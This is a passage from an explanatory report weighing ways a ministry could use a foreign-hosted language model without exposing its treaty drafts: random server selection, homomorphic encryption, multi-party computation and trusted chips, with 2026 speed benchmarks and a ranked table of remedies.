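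Under foreign hosting, the ministry could choose the server at random. If it had a list of 1,000 machines and drew one for each negotiation, a host that had extracted the keys of ten would have a 1 per cent chance of being able to impersonate the chosen machine. The host could respond by attacking all 1,000, which would take 250 hours at 15 minutes a machine, the time the Ritual employee gives for TEE.fail. A state could do that, but it would have to involve more people and keep the work secret for longer.

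### Could encryption replace trusted chips?

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with numbers it can't read. The ministry turns its query into numbers and encrypts them with a key that never leaves the building. When the server adds or multiplies the encrypted numbers, the result is the encrypted sum or product, so it can run the whole model and return an answer that only the ministry can decrypt. The server can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it must refresh the data through a step called bootstrapping. In the set-up that Kanpak and Unat (2026) describe in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, the limit is 13. Each bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, and generating one token with GPT-2, a small, old model, requires 1,072 of them.

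Multi-party computation divides a secret among several computers. Suppose the ministry's final quota is 12,000 tonnes. It gives one server a random number, 81,340, and the other 30,660. These add up to 112,000, and the last five digits give the quota. Each number alone looks random. The servers can add such shares separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare them, so running a language model requires a great deal of traffic. If the servers pool their shares, they can recover the secret. In another version, the ministry and the model's owner are the two parties, so neither has to reveal its secret to anyone.

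Here, multiplying the servers' risks gives the chance of exposing a draft as well as a key. With the invented 5 per cent risk for each server, that chance would be 0.25 per cent for two independent servers. Two American cloud companies might not be independent, for the same reason that the ministry worries about Google, Intel and NVIDIA.

Neither technique relies on a chipmaker's signature, but both have other gaps. In the homomorphic systems, the server holds the weights in readable form. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that Themis, their open-source system for running a language model on encrypted prompts, doesn't protect the weights. Such a system could suit a developer that runs its own machines, but not local hosting. The server's operator could still see each prompt's length and arrival time. These systems also depend on the server following the agreed steps. If it didn't, it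 could return bad advice on the treaty, although it still couldn't read the draft.

Multi-party systems often depend on an outside party. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) presents a system up to 1.5 times as fast as its best predecessor, but it assumes two servers that don't collude and a trusted dealer that prepares random data for them in advance. It also treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. Adding parties slows computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a tiny neural network took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four, excluding delays from a real communication network.

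### How slow encrypted language models are

The newest results for generating text come from homomorphic encryption. *ROSETTA* (2026), published in September, reports 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on one A100 GPU, excluding the time to read the prompt. In February, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) had reported 1.6 minutes per token for the same model, but *ROSETTA* reports 8.2 to 9.8 minutes for its own reimplementation of that method. For multi-party computation, *From Models to Services* (2026) cites about 5 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, using three parties.

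Reading a prompt is faster, because the server can process all the prompt's tokens together. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) ran an encrypted 128-token prompt through Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100, or 25.3 seconds on eight. Two months earlier, Fan and colleagues had needed 366 seconds on one H100.

An ordinary server has to read all the model's weights from memory for each token it generates. Llama-3-8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes, and an A100 GPU can read roughly 2,000 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 8 milliseconds.

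| Method | Model | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, calculated minimum | 8 billion weights | One token, one A100 | 0.008 seconds |
| Homomorphic, *ROSETTA* | 8 billion weights | One token, one A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes |
| Homomorphic, Yu and colleagues | 8 billion weights | One token, GPU | 1.6 minutes |
| Homomorphic, Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | One token, one H100 | 9.1 minutes |
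| Multi-party, cited in *From Models to Services* | 7 billion weights | One token, three parties | About 5 minutes |
| Homomorphic, You and colleagues | 8 billion weights | Reading 128 tokens, one H100 | 94.5 seconds |

In other homomorphic systems, the user's computer normally has to decrypt each result, choose the next token and send it back. Kanpak and Unat's server chooses the token under encryption, so the ministry could send a question and disconnect. Choosing tokens this way adds about 2 per cent to the server's time per token.

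At ROSETTA's best speed, a 500-token answer would take 43 hours, about 40,000 times as long as the ordinary minimum. Speeds would have to double about fifteen times to close that gap. At the current best speed, the host would need about 430 GPUs working around the clock to answer the 240 questions the fisheries lawyers ask on their busiest day, unless it found a way to process several questions together. By comparison, confidential mode on a GPU slows a model by at most about 40 per cent in most tests.

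The ministry would also gain little from an encrypted service for a model this small. Llama-3-8B's weights are public, so the lawyers could run it on a single GPU in their own office without showing their drafts to anyone. They want a foreign host because frontier models are better, and a model with two trillion weights is 250 times the size of Llama-3-8B.

Specialised systems can come much closer to normal speed. *CipherGenome* (2026) processes a stretch of 1,024 genetic tokens in 5.03 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds without protection. But the user's computer does part of the computation in every layer, and in a similar configuration it exchanged about 9 megabytes per token with the host. At that rate, the whole stretch would require about 9 gigabytes of data, which would take more than a minute to transfer on a fast office connection.

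### Ranking the remedies

This ranking is a judgement of how much each remedy could reduce the ministry's and the model owner's need to trust others, using the technology of late 2026. The order would change if the ministry feared a rogue employee more than the host's government.

| Rank | Remedy | Trust it removes today | Trust that remains | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jointly guarded premises | That the other side won't open the server | Chipmaker, software | Ordinary equipment; hard to negotiate |
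| 2 | Verifier run by each state | The host's word about the software | Chipmaker, whoever holds the machine | Ready; needs a few skilled staff |
| 3 | Two approvals for each key | Any single key service or employee | Chipmaker | Ready; more outages |
| 4 | Leaving out the GPU | NVIDIA | CPU maker, whoever holds the machine | Ready for small models; about 14 times slower |
| 5 | Proof of location | That the machine isn't in an outsider's laboratory | Operator of the data centre | Early; cheap for a few servers |
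| 6 | Random selection | That nobody has prepared a special chip or server | Flaws in every chip | Possible now; examination destroys chips |
| 7 | Open root of trust | Part of the chipmaker's secret firmware | The rest of the chip, its factory | Early; cheap, but the ministry must wait for new hardware |
| 8 | Domestic accelerator | Foreign chipmakers, for a state that has its own | The domestic chipmaker | One-chip prototype; very expensive to develop |
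| 9 | Homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation | None for frontier models; nearly all chipmakers in principle | Honest calculation; often the host's care of the weights, or servers that don't collude | Tens of thousands of times slower |

Joint guarding comes first because, without it, a host with $1,000 of equipment can forge the report that the ministry's verifier checks. The verifier is a close second because guards can't tell whether the host has loaded the wrong software. A ministry that can't get its guards into the building should still run a verifier. The host would then have to attack the hardware or find a flaw in the software, instead of just approving a program that copies the drafts.
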